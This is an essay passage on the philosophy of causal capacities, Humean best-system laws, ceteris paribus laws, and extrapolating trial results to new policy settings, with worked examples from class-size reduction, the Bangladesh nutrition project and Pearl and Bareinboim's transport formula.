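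This seems to let her explain away any failure. If a factor does not have its usual effect, she can say that something opposed it or that an interaction changed it. But these explanations make different predictions if there is an established rule for combining contributions. If the rule is simple addition, contributions of +5 and −3 that merely oppose each other total +2, so a repeatable total of 0 would be evidence of an interaction. Without an independently tested rule, there can be no such evidence, and the charge that her claims are untestable is stronger.

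Cartwright's own tax example is a more awkward case. She describes A/D as the strength of the tax's capacity to affect the price, but A and D depend on the economy, so the strength and even the direction of the effect change with the context, and only the formula stays the same. An economist who had measured a 20p rise in one economy would be wrong to expect it in another, even though Cartwright would say the capacity is the same in both.

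Cartwright and Pemberton try to keep powers stable by attributing this kind of variation to how the parts are arranged. A lever, a valve and a pulley do nothing useful in a heap, but arranged correctly they make a cistern. Each part contributes what it always does, they say, provided that it exercises its power "properly", and the assembled cistern has a power to flush that none of its parts has. They admit that their account still needs rules for how powers combine, and that these rules may not come from the powers themselves.

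### Powers or invariant relations

Even if all these objections fail, and factors do carry something stable from the laboratory to the world, it might be only a stable relation between variables. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, calls a generalisation invariant if it would continue to hold under interventions. An intervention on X changes X in such a way that any change in Y happens only because X changed. Falling air pressure, for example, lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms. If someone picked readings at random and fixed the needle at each one, storms would no longer follow low readings. The relation between readings and storms is therefore not invariant, and the barometer does not cause the storms.

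Invariance comes in degrees, and a relation can be invariant within a range of conditions but break down outside it. This suits the evidence about stability, which always covers a limited range. Cartwright's position is closer to this view than it sounds. She notes in *The Dappled World* that her account of the planets does not need the capacity of masses to attract each other to be universal, and that a weaker assumption would do.

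Woodward's idea also gives another way to describe her main example. Suppose that two bodies repel each other electrically with a force of 5 units and attract each other by gravity with a force of 3, so the total force pushes them apart with 2 units. Doubling one of the charges raises the repulsion to 10 and the total to 7, an increase of 5. Without gravity, the total would rise from 5 to 10, also an increase of 5. We can say that the total force changes by the same amount in both settings without claiming that the repulsion exists as a separate force or that charge is a power. The third premise is then true, but the fourth does not follow from it.

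Cartwright has several arguments for describing such cases in terms of powers. She argues that the observations on which science rests are already about powers. She says that people experience pinches, houses and aspirins, and understand these largely by what they can do, and that the "pure" data of the Humeans are a philosophical invention. Cartwright and Pemberton argue that laws without powers would have to be impossibly detailed. A law for one toilet cistern would need to mention the state of its rubber seal, the vibrations from passing buses and the pull of the Moon. Cartwright (2007), in *What makes a capacity a disposition?*, adds that ascriptions of capacities do not reduce to conditionals about non-dispositional properties.

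These arguments are against people who want to describe the world without causal notions, and Woodward is not one of them. He defines an intervention by what it does and does not cause, and acknowledges that his account does not reduce causation to anything else. He can also explain why experimenters use small masses to test Coulomb's law. Gravity also affects the bodies' motion, and a good test changes the charge while keeping other causes from varying with it. He does not need a law that covers every detail of the cistern, because a relation between pulling the chain and flushing can be invariant under many changes without being exact or universal.

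Cartwright and Pemberton say that they accept powers on practical grounds, because scientists predict and build things by considering what each part contributes. Woodward's account can accommodate the same practice, so practical grounds do not favour powers over invariant relations. Powers are also meant to explain why these relations are stable. Glennan thinks that most capacities can be explained by the structure of the things that have them. Aspirin relieves pain because its molecules block an enzyme that helps to produce it, and a pharmacologist who knows this can predict some of the conditions in which aspirin will not work. But nobody knows of any such structure in an electron. Cartwright says that it is the nature of charge to make the contribution it does, while Humeans look for an explanation in the overall pattern of events. Neither answer gives a physicist a way to predict where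 Coulomb's law might fail.

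## Explaining capacities without powers: the Humean replies

Cartwright argued from shielded experiments that a factor carries a capacity from the laboratory into other settings. A follower of Hume can agree that something stays the same across these settings but deny that it is a power. On the Humean view, the pattern of particular facts fixes all the laws and dispositions, and there are no necessary connections between distinct events. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* quotes Lewis's description of the world as "a vast mosaic of local matters of particular fact". The basic facts are which non-dispositional properties occur at which points of space and time. An electron's charge and a nearby electron's movement away from it are separate facts, and either could have held without the other.

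### Laws as the best summary

Lewis's best-system account, which builds on Mill and Frank Ramsey, explains how such a world can have laws. Suppose someone knew every particular fact and tried to organise this knowledge into deductive systems, each consisting of true axioms and the theorems that follow from them. A system is stronger the more information it contains about the world, and simpler the fewer and shorter its axioms. These aims compete, since a system whose only axiom is "2 + 2 = 4" is very simple but contains no information about what happens, while a system that lists every fact as an axiom is very strong but not at all simple. For Lewis, a law is a true generalisation that is an axiom or theorem of the system with the best balance of simplicity and strength. Where chance is involved, the balance also includes fit, which is how probable a system makes the actual course of events.

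The account can distinguish Bird's two regularities about spheres without giving uranium a dispositional nature. The best system probably contains quantum theory, which, together with a description of uranium, implies that no very large sphere of it lasts. The corresponding claim about gold would need an axiom of its own, which would make the system less simple and hardly any stronger. Loewer's *Humean Supervenience* (1996) is a leading defence of the account. Callender and Cohen (2010) report in *Special Sciences, Conspiracy and the Better Best System Account of Lawhood* that Loewer argues laws of this kind can explain events, gain support from their instances and support counterfactuals.

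### From laws to dispositions

Lewis explains dispositions in terms of laws, by way of counterfactuals and causation. The laws help determine which possible situations are most similar to the actual one, and therefore which counterfactuals are true. Counterfactuals determine what causes what, and his reformed analysis defines a disposition by what an intrinsic property and a stimulus would jointly cause. A glass, for example, has a certain arrangement of molecules, which is not itself a disposition. In the most similar situations where something strikes the glass, events follow our laws from the blow onward, and it breaks. Its fragility consists only in this arrangement and these laws. Similarly, the effects of charge depend on the laws, whereas essentialists hold that they depend on the nature of charge itself.

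Masks are counterexamples to the last stage, since the reformed analysis wrongly implies that a packed cup is not fragile. But the Humean view does not depend on that analysis, because it requires only that two worlds with exactly the same pattern of facts never differ in their laws or dispositions. This could be true even if nobody can define "fragile" in other terms.

Troy Cross's *Goodbye, Humean Supervenience* objects that each of Lewis's basic qualities necessarily occurs in exactly the same things as some disposition. If properties that necessarily occur in the same things are identical, as Lewis held, then his basic qualities are dispositions. A Humean who accepts this argument can still reject necessary connections between distinct events, but can no longer say that the view starts from non-dispositional properties.

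### Why laboratory results carry over

Suppose ten kinds of influence can act on a body, and each can be present or absent. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. One system might have a separate law of motion for each combination. Another might have ten laws, one for each influence's contribution, and an eleventh for adding the contributions. If the contributions add in every combination, the two systems imply the same motions, but the second is far simpler. The best system would therefore contain Coulomb's law as a rule about what charge contributes in every setting, shielded or not.

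This is the Humean answer to Cartwright. Her third premise was that scientists can reasonably use shielded results elsewhere only if something stable carries over. Humeans can accept this, because the stability is itself part of the pattern that the best system summarises. They can also explain why experimenters test Coulomb's law with small masses. The total force pushing two like-charged bodies apart is:

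F = kq₁q₂/r² − Gm₁m₂/r²

As the masses get smaller, the second term approaches zero and the measured force approaches the first term. An experimenter who wants to find one term in a sum can do so most easily where the other terms vanish. We can explain this without saying what charge would do by its nature if nothing hindered it.

The answer leaves a gap between the best system, which summarises the whole of history, and what scientists know. An experimenter has seen only a small part of that history and has to guess that the rest follows the same rule. But a believer in capacities also has to guess that charges outside the laboratory have the same capacity as those inside it, and the evidence for both guesses is the same. Dorst's *Toward a Best Predictive System Account of Laws of Nature* proposes replacing Lewis's balance of simplicity and strength with standards aimed at prediction. A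 rule that people can learn in one setting and use in another would do well on such standards.

Callender and Cohen also object that capacities require us to posit too much. Cartwright explains why aspirin relieves headaches by positing a capacity that is not part of the Humean mosaic, and she does not think that physical facts fix all other facts. Callender and Cohen reply that if science gives us reason to believe anything, it is that large things consist of small ones. This is a good objection to Cartwright's view that no science is more basic than the rest, but not to powers in general, because someone could hold that aspirin's capacity comes entirely from the powers of its particles.

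### Laws with exceptions

Capacities seemed most useful for laws with exceptions. Callender and Cohen's main example is Malthus's law of population growth:

P(t) = P₀eʳᵗ

P₀ is the initial population, r the growth rate and t the time. If r is 0.5 per year, 100 rabbits become about 272 in two years. Foxes or a drought may keep the number down, so ecologists treat the law as describing what a population does by default, much as Newton's first law describes how a body moves when no force acts on it.

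Lewis's account has trouble with this law for two reasons. First, he allowed the competing systems to mention only perfectly natural properties, such as charge and mass, and being a rabbit is not one of them. Defining "rabbit" in terms of particles would take a description too long for any simple system to contain. Second, the law has exceptions, and Lewis required laws to be true.

Cohen and Callender's *A better best system account of lawhood* (2009) removes the first difficulty by choosing a best system separately for each vocabulary. Ecologists can ask which system best summarises the world in terms of rabbits, foxes and birth rates, and the generalisations in that system are laws relative to that vocabulary. Ecology's laws need not follow from those of physics, although the physical facts still fix how many rabbits there are. As for exceptions, according to the 2010 paper, an incomplete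 generalisation may be so much simpler than any complete one that it belongs in the best system. But if "populations grow exponentially" is meant to cover every population, it is false, not just incomplete, so a best system with only true axioms needs a different sentence.

Schrenk (2014), in *Better Best Systems and the Issue of CP-Laws*, supplies one by listing the exceptions individually. Suppose there are only 1,000 tigers in all of history and all but two, Siegfried and Roy, have black and orange stripes. One system could state that every tiger except Siegfried and Roy is striped. Another could state that a tiger has a 99.8 per cent chance of being striped, which is simpler but weaker, because it does not specify which tigers lack stripes. Which of them is better depends on the rest of the system. In general, if a₁ to aₙ are the exceptions, the law has the form:

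∀u((Fu & u ≠ a₁ & … & u ≠ aₙ) → Gu)

Biologists cannot write out such a list. On Schrenk's account, when they say "tigers are striped, ceteris paribus", they express trust that some completed version belongs to the best system for biology. This avoids Lange's dilemma, because the completed sentence is true and not trivial. Schrenk applies the same method to fundamental physics. If Coulomb's law failed in one sphere a nanometre across for one nanosecond, a version that excluded this region could still be a law.

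However, a list of individual exceptions doesn't help predict a new case. The next unstriped tiger is on the list, but nobody can know that before seeing it. A list of the glasses that survived a blow also doesn't explain what they had in common. Schrenk intends his method only for exceptions that have no general description. If scientists can find one, such as packing, it should go into the law. He suggests supplementing his account of physical laws with Hüttemann's dispositional one for guidance in practice. The list may therefore determine what makes a ceteris paribus law true, while people use dispositions to judge when to rely on it.

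Schrenk also recommends a variant that Matthias Unterhuber proposed in 2014, which handles many exceptions more usefully. It allows the best system to contain generic sentences such as "birds can fly", which remain true despite penguins. The system can also contain "penguins cannot fly", and when two generic sentences conflict, the one about the more specific kind takes priority. Someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird should infer that Tweety can fly, but should drop this conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. The same rule could cover "uranium above its critical mass chain-reacts" and "uranium with boron rods in it does not". Such a system can be both simpler and more informative than one with strict laws, but it gives the right answer only about interferers it mentions.

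Backmann and Reutlinger, in *Better Best Systems*, object that having a separate system for each science still leaves ceteris paribus conditions and idealisation unexplained. Schrenk, in *Properties for and of Better Best Systems*, points out that the properties a special science studies may already be dispositional. Toxicologists, for instance, classify substances as poisonous. If the facts a best system summarises include which substances are poisonous, the system cannot be the source of dispositions. A Humean would have to trace the property of being poisonous back to chemistry and physics, which makes the special sciences less independent than Callender and Cohen hoped.

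John Earman and John Roberts think the search for ceteris paribus laws is a mistake. Their *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* (1999) attributes it to a "misguided egalitarianism about the sciences". They say philosophers assume that biology and economics have such laws, then argue that physics must have them too, so that the other sciences do not seem inferior. They deny that fundamental physics has such laws, and argue that nobody has given an acceptable account of what would make one true or keep it from being trivial. If they are right about physics, a strict system of force laws does everything there that Cartwright wanted capacities to do. Their view helps an ecologist less, since she still needs to know when to rely on Malthus's law.

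### Views that combine powers with Humean ideas

Handfield tries to keep powers while explaining away the necessary connections that Humeans reject. His *Humean Dispositionalism* (2008) starts from the fact that every triangle has angles, a connection that nobody finds mysterious. Being a triangle is a structural property, and having angles is part of that structure. Handfield treats the manifestation of a power as a process that also has a structure. The normal process in which salt dissolves has salt as one of its parts, so something with a different chemical make-up, such as polythene, cannot take part in it. If a sorcerer puts salt into solution by magic, that is a different type of process and does not manifest the same power.

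Not every process that contains a property can count as the manifestation of a power. A nuclear scientist might have a quirk that leads her to turn lead into gold whenever someone sprinkles salt on it, but lead does not have the power to turn into gold when salted. Handfield therefore relies on pure processes, which are closed to outside influences and begin only with things that have either the property in question or the stimulus. He defines a property as conferring a power if it is intrinsic and occurs as a cause in a possible pure process of the right type. An actual process counts as a manifestation if it resembles a pure one closely enough.

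Handfield has to assume that no pure process exists in which salt turns lead into gold. This looks like the kind of unexplained necessity Humeans dislike. He answers that someone who knew little geometry might likewise wonder why no flat triangle has angles that add up to 190 degrees, and that we know equally little about the structure of processes. He also admits that he has shown only that salt *might* dissolve in water. To conclude that it would, he needs an account of how probable each manifestation is. The powers in his account are therefore closer to Vetter's potentialities than to anything that could ground a law.

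In *Half-Baked Humeanism*, Simpson questions whether quantum physics allows causal processes to be isolated as Handfield requires. When particles are entangled, the state of the whole is not just the combined states of its parts, so it is unclear which power belongs to which particle. Handfield needs isolation only as an ideal, but that ideal must still make physical sense.

Heather Demarest (2017) instead takes the basic properties to be powers, which produce what happens, and the laws to be only the best summary of what these powers can produce. Kimpton-Nye defends a view of this kind in *On Some Objections to the Powers-BSA*. He and Demarest think that laws describe the ways in which powers could be distributed in space and time, including combinations that never occur. Williams also combines powers with a best system, but he thinks that laws describe only the actual distribution. But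 scientists observe only one history, and different powers could have produced it while differing in what else they could produce. Even evidence of every event that ever happens might then fail to show which summary is correct.

### Whether a summary can explain

The main objection to Humean laws is that they cannot explain the events they summarise. David Armstrong made the charge in 1983, and it is usually put as an argument that the explanation is circular:

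1. Coulomb's law helps explain why these two charged balls repel each other.
2. For a Humean, Coulomb's law is a law partly because these two balls, along with many others, repel each other.
3. So the balls' repelling each other helps explain itself.

Loewer answers that "explain" has two meanings here. The particular facts metaphysically explain the law by making it a law. The law scientifically explains a particular fact by showing how it fits into a general pattern. The explanations are circular only if they are of the same kind.

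Lange replied in 2013 that the two kinds of explanation are connected, because if one fact scientifically explains another, whatever makes the first fact hold also helps explain the second scientifically. For example, a balloon expands because the pressure inside is higher than the pressure outside. The pressure inside consists in molecules hitting the rubber, so their impacts help explain the expansion. By the same reasoning, the balls' repulsion would help explain itself scientifically.

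Lange's principle is plausible for the balloon, where the molecules push on the rubber. It is less plausible when the explaining fact is a generalisation. A Humean can say that the law explains the repulsion because a short set of axioms covers it together with countless other events, and that a single instance can help make the law true without giving us this information. This answers the charge of circularity only for people who think that fitting an event into a pattern is enough to explain it.

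Many believers in powers want an explanation to identify what brings an event about. Vetter (2020), in *Explanatory dispositionalism*, puts this demand at the centre of the anti-Humean position. Humeans agree that a summary does not bring anything about. As Hildebrand (2020) describes their view, the pattern as a whole has no deeper metaphysical explanation. This seems to make the regularity of the world a gigantic coincidence. Callender and Cohen consider a similar complaint about the special sciences, that particles would have to move in just the right ways for rabbits to obey Malthus's law. They reply that a brute fact can be surprising without being objectively improbable, because nothing is improbable unless some law or theory assigns it a low chance. Humeans can give a similar reply about the world's regularity, because on Lewis's view chances come from the best system. That system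 has to fit the actual course of events, so it is unlikely to assign the regularity a low chance, and there are no chances outside it.

The reply removes the objection about improbability, but it does not satisfy the wish for an explanation. Powers partly satisfy it, since charges with a stable nature would be expected to keep behaving in the same way. But a believer in powers has to accept, without further explanation, that charge has this nature and that the world contains so many particles with the same few powers. The Humean accepts more unexplained facts but avoids the kind of necessity that comes with powers, which Humeans find obscure. Loewer's distinction defends Humean laws against the accusation of circularity, but it does not enable them to provide the explanation that powers offer.

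### An interferer that nobody has tested

Michael Tooley described a case in 1977 about an interaction that never takes place. Suppose there are ten kinds of fundamental particle, and so 55 kinds of pair, counting pairs of the same kind. Scientists have found a separate law for 54 of them, but particles of kinds X and Y never meet. A believer in powers can say that the natures of X and Y determine what they would do if they met. If the 54 laws have nothing in common, a Humean has to say that there is no law about X and Y, and perhaps no fact about what they would do. Many people find that hard to accept. Callender and Cohen, following Earman and Loewer, answer that such cases assume what they are meant to prove, namely that there are laws beyond those in the best system.

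The disagreement does not lead to different predictions. If the 54 laws all follow from one formula, both sides will use the formula to predict what X and Y would do. If the laws have nothing in common, a believer in powers knows that there is an answer but has no better idea than the Humean of what it is.

The same is true of an untested interferer. Suppose two bodies repel each other with a force of 5 units and attract each other with a force of 3, and a new influence, measured alone, pushes them apart with a force of 1. Anyone who trusts the rule of addition will predict a net repulsion of 3. If the net force is 0 instead, a Humean will conclude that the best system needs a further rule for this combination, and Cartwright will conclude that an interaction has changed one of the capacities. Neither has to give up their general view. Before the test, their confidence in the prediction should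 depend on how widely people have tested the rule of addition, and believing in powers does not add to that evidence.

Physics may still count against particular versions of the Humean view. Tim Maudlin argues that quantum entanglement conflicts with it, because Humeans must say that the states of individual space-time points determine the state of the whole world. Bhogal and Perry, in *What the Humean Should Say About Entanglement*, reply that entanglement refutes only a stronger principle, which Humeans have no special reason to accept. Neil Dewar finds two problems with a recent Humean reply, one about whether quantities have determinate values and one about its fit with scientific practice. But even if Maudlin is right, his argument defeats only the claim that the basic facts are local. Handfield notes that Lewis defended that claim only as possibly true, and a Humean could accept entangled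 states as basic facts while denying necessary connections between distinct events.

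## Carrying a causal claim from the study to a new setting

Humeans and believers in powers both have to predict the effects of untested combinations of causes from past observations. In physics they can often rely on a well-tested rule for adding forces. Governments rarely have such a rule for predicting whether a policy that succeeded elsewhere would succeed at home. Success elsewhere does not guarantee success at home, because the two places may differ in something the policy needs.

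Evidence that a policy worked often comes from a randomised trial, in which researchers assign a treatment by chance and compare the average outcomes of those who received it and those who did not. Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright's *Understanding and Misunderstanding Randomized Controlled Trials* (2018) argues that people often expect too much of such trials. Chance makes the two groups alike only on average over many repetitions, so in a single trial they may differ in ways that affect the outcome. Even a perfect trial measures only an average effect among the people who took part. An average gain of 5 points could mean that everyone gained 5, or that half gained 10 because they had something the treatment needs and the other half gained nothing. Deaton and Cartwright conclude that trials help with prediction only when researchers combine them with other work on why a treatment has its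 effect.

Hardie and Cartwright (2012), in *Evidence alone is not enough*, divide the missing information into two parts. The policy must be able to play the same causal role in the new setting, helping to produce the outcome by the same kind of route. Its support factors, which they also call helping factors, must be present too. These are the other conditions a cause needs to have its effect, as a struck match needs oxygen to light. A larger or more careful trial in the original setting can't establish that these conditions hold in the new one.

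### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In a trial in the late 1980s, Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils in 79 schools to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25. Alan Krueger estimated in 1999 that small classes raised pupils' standardised test scores by about four percentile points in their first year. In 1996 California began reducing classes for the same age group from about 30 pupils to 20, with disappointing results.

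Sixty pupils fill two classes of 30 or three classes of 20, so California needed about 50% more teachers and classrooms across the whole state in a short time. Hardie and Cartwright identify adequate teachers and space as the support factors that California lacked. They say that planners could have identified these factors by asking how small classes had helped in Tennessee and what else had to be in place, a process they call horizontal search.

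California's policy itself created the shortage of qualified teachers. Counting them beforehand would not have been enough, because there may have been plenty for the old class sizes. The policy resembled a fink because the change that was supposed to produce the benefit also removed something the benefit depended on. The Tennessee trial was too small to affect the supply of teachers this way.

Smaller classes in California still seem to have raised pupils' scores in reading and mathematics, other things being equal, according to a 2009 study by Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin. But hiring more teachers lowered their average quality in some schools, which offset part or all of the gain. The disappointing overall result is therefore compatible with the claim that small classes have a capacity to improve learning.

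### A nutrition project in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Hardie and Cartwright's other main example is a project in Bangladesh to reduce malnutrition among young children, modelled on one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The World Bank's *India Tamil Nadu Integrated Nutrition Project* records that the Bank approved a credit of 32 million dollars for the Indian project in 1980. Heaver's *India's Tamil Nadu Nutrition Program* (2002) describes the programme as one of very few in the world to have reduced malnutrition on a large scale and over a long period. Rol and Cartwright's *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012) reports that when the Bank supported the Bangladesh project in the 1990s, it used the Indian design as a blueprint and made little effort to adapt it.

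The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project monitored children's growth, gave extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women, and advised mothers about nutrition. Its planners thought bad feeding practices caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did. They aimed to reduce severe malnutrition by 40 per cent and moderate malnutrition by 25 per cent in the project areas. The World Bank's 2005 evaluation, *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, estimated that the project had reduced malnutrition by at most 5 per cent.

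The evaluators looked for the reason by checking each step between the project's activities and children's health:

| What the plan required | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Advice reaches the people who control children's food | The project mainly advised women, but men do the shopping. Only 17 per cent of married women in male-headed households decided on daily purchases, and 10 per cent of those living with a mother-in-law |
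| Malnourished children receive extra food | About 70 per cent of eligible children did not |
| Mothers of these children also receive advice | Over a third said that they had never discussed nutrition with project workers or attended a meeting about it |
| Mothers act on what they learn | Many did not, often because they lacked time or money |
| Pregnant women eat the extra food themselves | 32 per cent said they shared it, and others ate less of their usual food |
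| Women gain enough weight in pregnancy to have heavier babies | The project added little more than a kilogram, which other evidence suggests would add only about 20 grams to a baby's weight |

Cartwright's discussions of the case have made the first row well known. Advice to mothers cannot do much for a child's diet if someone else buys the food and decides who eats it. In their book on evidence-based policy, Cartwright and Hardie recommend "vertical search", which means looking for a more general description of what worked. "Advising mothers improves children's diets" may be true in Tamil Nadu and not in Bangladesh, while "advising whoever controls the food improves children's diets" may be true in both. The general claim is more likely to hold in a new place, but to use it one has to find out who controls the food there.

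The evaluation doesn't show how much of the shortfall each row explains, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole failure to mothers-in-law and husbands. The failure was also only partial. The evaluators' best estimate is that extra food raised the weight of children under one by about 0.6 standard deviations compared with what it would have been without the food, though they admit they lacked an ideal comparison group. The food had the expected effect on many of the children who ate it, but most eligible children received none.

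The project's estimated effect also declined over time. Children's measurements showed a small but statistically significant improvement in 1998, but by 2003 most of the effects were smaller and no longer significant. The World Bank suggests that the quality of the work may have declined, or that areas outside the project caught up. Rice harvests and incomes had risen, and the real price of rice had fallen by 14 per cent between the early and late 1990s and by a further 15 per cent from 1999 to 2002. Since the project helped severely malnourished children most, cheaper food would have reduced its effect by leaving fewer children in that condition. If this explanation is right, a finding from 1998 would have been a poor guide to the project's effect in 2003, even in the same villages.

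The evaluators also discuss the claim that women who marry later usually have fewer children, which holds in many countries but probably applies little in Bangladesh. Half of Bangladeshi women married by 14, and raising the age of marriage for girls of 13 or younger did not change when they had their first child. Most women also planned to have three or four children, which a woman can do whether she starts at 15 or at 20. Later marriage would therefore not play its usual causal role, and adding support factors would not help much.

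### The transport formula

When two populations differ only in how many people of each kind they contain, there is an exact way to adjust a result. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the trial has measured the effect separately in each age group, we can multiply each group's effect by that group's share of New York's population and add the results:

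effect in the target = Σ over groups z of (effect in the study among z) × (target's share of z)

The original version is about the probability of an outcome y when someone sets the treatment to x. With P for the study population and P* for the target, it is:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Suppose that a treatment raises a score by 10 points among the young and by 2 among the old. If 80 per cent of the target population is young, the average effect there is:

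(0.8 × 10) + (0.2 × 2) = 8.4

If only 30 per cent is young, it is:

(0.3 × 10) + (0.7 × 2) = 4.4

If half the people in the trial were young, the trial's average would be 6, which would be wrong for both targets. The calculation requires a trial in the first population but only a census in the second.

The formula assumes that people in the same group respond to the treatment in the same way in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim represent this assumption in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram with an extra mark at each variable whose causes may work differently in the two populations. In the age example, the diagram marks age but not the outcome. More generally, the formula requires that once we know a person's group and treatment, the person's city gives no further information about the outcome.

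Whether this is so depends on what causes the effect to vary, as their second example shows. Suppose that nobody has recorded age, and the trial instead sorted people by how well they speak the language. Language skill makes no difference to the treatment, but it is related to age, which does. With invented figures, let half the people in the study be young and half be skilled, and let 75 per cent of the skilled and 25 per cent of the unskilled be young. The effect is then 8 points among the skilled and 4 among the unskilled. In the target, 70 per cent are skilled, so the formula gives:

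(0.7 × 8) + (0.3 × 4) = 6.8

This figure could be too high. If the target has the same mix of ages as the study and its residents learn the language earlier, the true effect is still 6. The figure could also be far too low. If people learn the language at the same ages in both places and the target has more skilled people because 90 per cent of its residents are young, the true effect is 9.2. Data on language skill alone cannot distinguish these cases, so one has to know why the populations differ as well as how much.

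A different adjustment is needed when the treatment changes the variable that defines the groups. A drug may reduce heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. The groups should then be weighted by how common each cholesterol level is among people in the target setting who take the drug, rather than among everyone there. To estimate these weights without another trial, researchers must also assume that nothing else affects both who takes the drug and their cholesterol.

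Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl have since extended the method. In 2012 they proved that if their rules cannot derive an average effect in the target from a given diagram, the available data cannot determine it without further assumptions. In 2013 they showed that researchers can sometimes work out an effect in a new population by combining studies from different populations, even when no single study would be enough.

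### How a missing support factor breaks the formula

In the target where 80 per cent of people are young, the formula predicts a gain of 8.4. Suppose the treatment does nothing without a support factor, such as a competent teacher, which everyone in the trial had. If only half the people in each age group in the target have it, the true average gain is half of 8.4, or 4.2. If nobody has it, the gain is zero.

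In principle, researchers could repair the formula by dividing people into four groups, by age and by whether they have the support factor. But everyone in the trial had the factor, so the trial did not measure the effect in the two groups without it. Adding more participants of the same kind would not help. Researchers would need a second trial that included people without the factor, or some other knowledge of how the treatment works. They would also have to suspect that the factor mattered, which is easy to overlook when everyone in the trial has it.

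Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, distinguishes three kinds of difference between populations. They may have different amounts of a factor that changes the effect, which reweighting is designed to deal with. The same factor may change the effect by different amounts or in opposite directions across populations. Finally, one of the populations may have no causal route from the treatment to the outcome.

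His example of the second kind is extra tuition for schoolchildren. In one population, tuition makes schooling more effective because it helps pupils review their lessons. In another, classmates look down on pupils who need it, and those pupils lose confidence and do worse in tests. Suppose the effect of schooling is b + gW, where W is the amount of extra tuition, b is the effect without extra tuition and g is the change in the effect per unit of tuition. In the study, b is 2, g is 1 and W is 3, so the effect is 5. In the target, W is 1, so adjusting only for the amount of tuition predicts an effect of 3. But if g is −1 there, the true effect is 1.

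### The extrapolator's circle

Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks raised a problem in 1996 with the obvious way to justify the formula, which is to check that the treatment works the same way in both populations. Daniel Steel later called this problem the extrapolator's circle. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y in the study population, and we want to know whether X causes Y in the target. If we confirm that both links exist in the target, we already have our answer and no longer need the study. If we don't, we are only assuming that the study applies.

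Steel's solution, in a 2008 book, is to compare only the stages where the mechanisms are likely to differ, and to choose late stages through which any effect must pass. His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould on food. It causes liver cancer in several animal species, though some are much more susceptible than others. People who had consumed it also had higher rates of liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which is itself a major cause of the disease. Steel argues that researchers did not have to trace every step by which the human body processes the poison. If exposure produces the same change in people as in animals at one of these late stages, any earlier differences have not stopped the effect from reaching that stage.

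Khosrowi notes that Julian Reiss questioned in 2010 whether this case avoids the circle. There is reason to share his doubt, because researchers need to know both that the poison reaches the late stage in humans and that this stage leads to cancer in humans. If human evidence establishes both, the animals are unnecessary. Steel's method therefore depends on using the animals as evidence for the last link, which requires justifying the assumption that this link is the same in humans. The method also can establish only that the poison causes cancer in humans, not how much cancer it causes.

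Khosrowi's own objection concerns policies that nobody has yet tried in the target. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused it. A government considering a new policy has no such record. Suppose giving away insecticide-treated bed nets reduced malaria in one country because people hung them over their beds. In another country, people might use them as fishing nets. If nobody there has ever had a bed net, there are no statistics on what people do with them or on whether hanging them reduces malaria. Handing out nets to find out would again make the first country's results unnecessary.

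Researchers can still learn something without handing out nets, by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes and by asking residents or people who know the area what would happen to the nets. Khosrowi recommends this kind of evidence, although economists have been reluctant to use it. He warns that people may misjudge what they would do or have a reason to give a false answer. Such evidence is better at showing whether a causal route exists than how large the effect will be. In *What's successful extrapolation?* (Khosrowi 2021), he requires that any method of extrapolation need no more evidence about the target than people can realistically obtain.

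The circle is less of an obstacle to predicting failure than to predicting success. Predicting that a policy will succeed requires reason to believe that every necessary link and support factor is present, whereas finding one missing can be enough to predict that it will fail or do much less than planned. In Bangladesh, household surveys could show who bought the food even if no one knew what effect the project would have. California's planners could likewise have worked out how many more teachers they would need. Either inquiry could have revealed a serious problem, though neither could have guaranteed success.

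Pearl and Bareinboim say that no one can justify carrying a result over without local knowledge, and their method starts from a diagram that already shows where the populations may differ. The method then identifies which assumptions a prediction depends on and which measurements would be useful. Recent work from Cartwright's side concentrates on how to obtain local knowledge. The working paper *Can I Make This Policy Work Here?* (Cartwright and colleagues 2026) calls for better "theories of change", step-by-step accounts of how a policy is supposed to have its effect, and uses a South African HIV/AIDS policy as its illustration.

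### What a capacity claim adds

Cartwright's argument from shielded experiments was meant to explain why results from one setting are useful in another. A claim about a capacity can add to the transport formula by giving a reason to expect the cause to contribute in settings outside the study. It may also help predict what happens in combinations the study did not include.

The second of these depends on how causes combine. Pearl and Bareinboim's basic method allows for the worst case, in which any variable might change the effect of any other. They note that more results carry over if investigators can assume that some factors do not interact. If contributions add, as forces do, a treatment raises scores by the same amount in the target as in the study, even if something else in the target lowers them. Without that assumption, the study does not determine what the treatment will do there.

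Support factors, however, do not simply add their contributions to the total. Small classes help pupils through what the teacher does with the extra time for each of them, so the lack of a competent teacher reduces the benefit itself rather than subtracting a fixed penalty from it. In simple cases the factors combine in a way closer to multiplication, and the result falls to zero when the support factor is absent. Knowing that small classes have a capacity to improve learning, and exactly how much they improved it in Tennessee, is therefore not enough to predict test scores in California.

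The capacity claim is more useful for deciding what to do about a disappointing result. If small classes can improve learning when there are enough good teachers, California could have trained teachers first and reduced class sizes more slowly, rather than giving up on smaller classes. But a defender of any failed policy can say that a support factor was missing. That explanation is credible only with independent evidence, such as Jepsen and Rivkin's finding that small classes helped when other things were equal, or the weight gained by the Bangladeshi children who received food. Woodward could describe the same evidence as a relation that is invariant only under some conditions.

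Even a well-supported capacity claim does not show whether a policy is worth its cost. The World Bank estimated that the Bangladesh project spent between 187 and 333 dollars for each child it brought out of malnutrition, as measured by weight for age. In a simulation, the figure fell to 110 dollars when the same money was spent on rice for families with children. But the simulation took its link between food and growth from other studies, so its result also depends on whether that link would hold in these households and on who would eat the rice.

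## Dispositions that depend on surroundings, and safety as one of them

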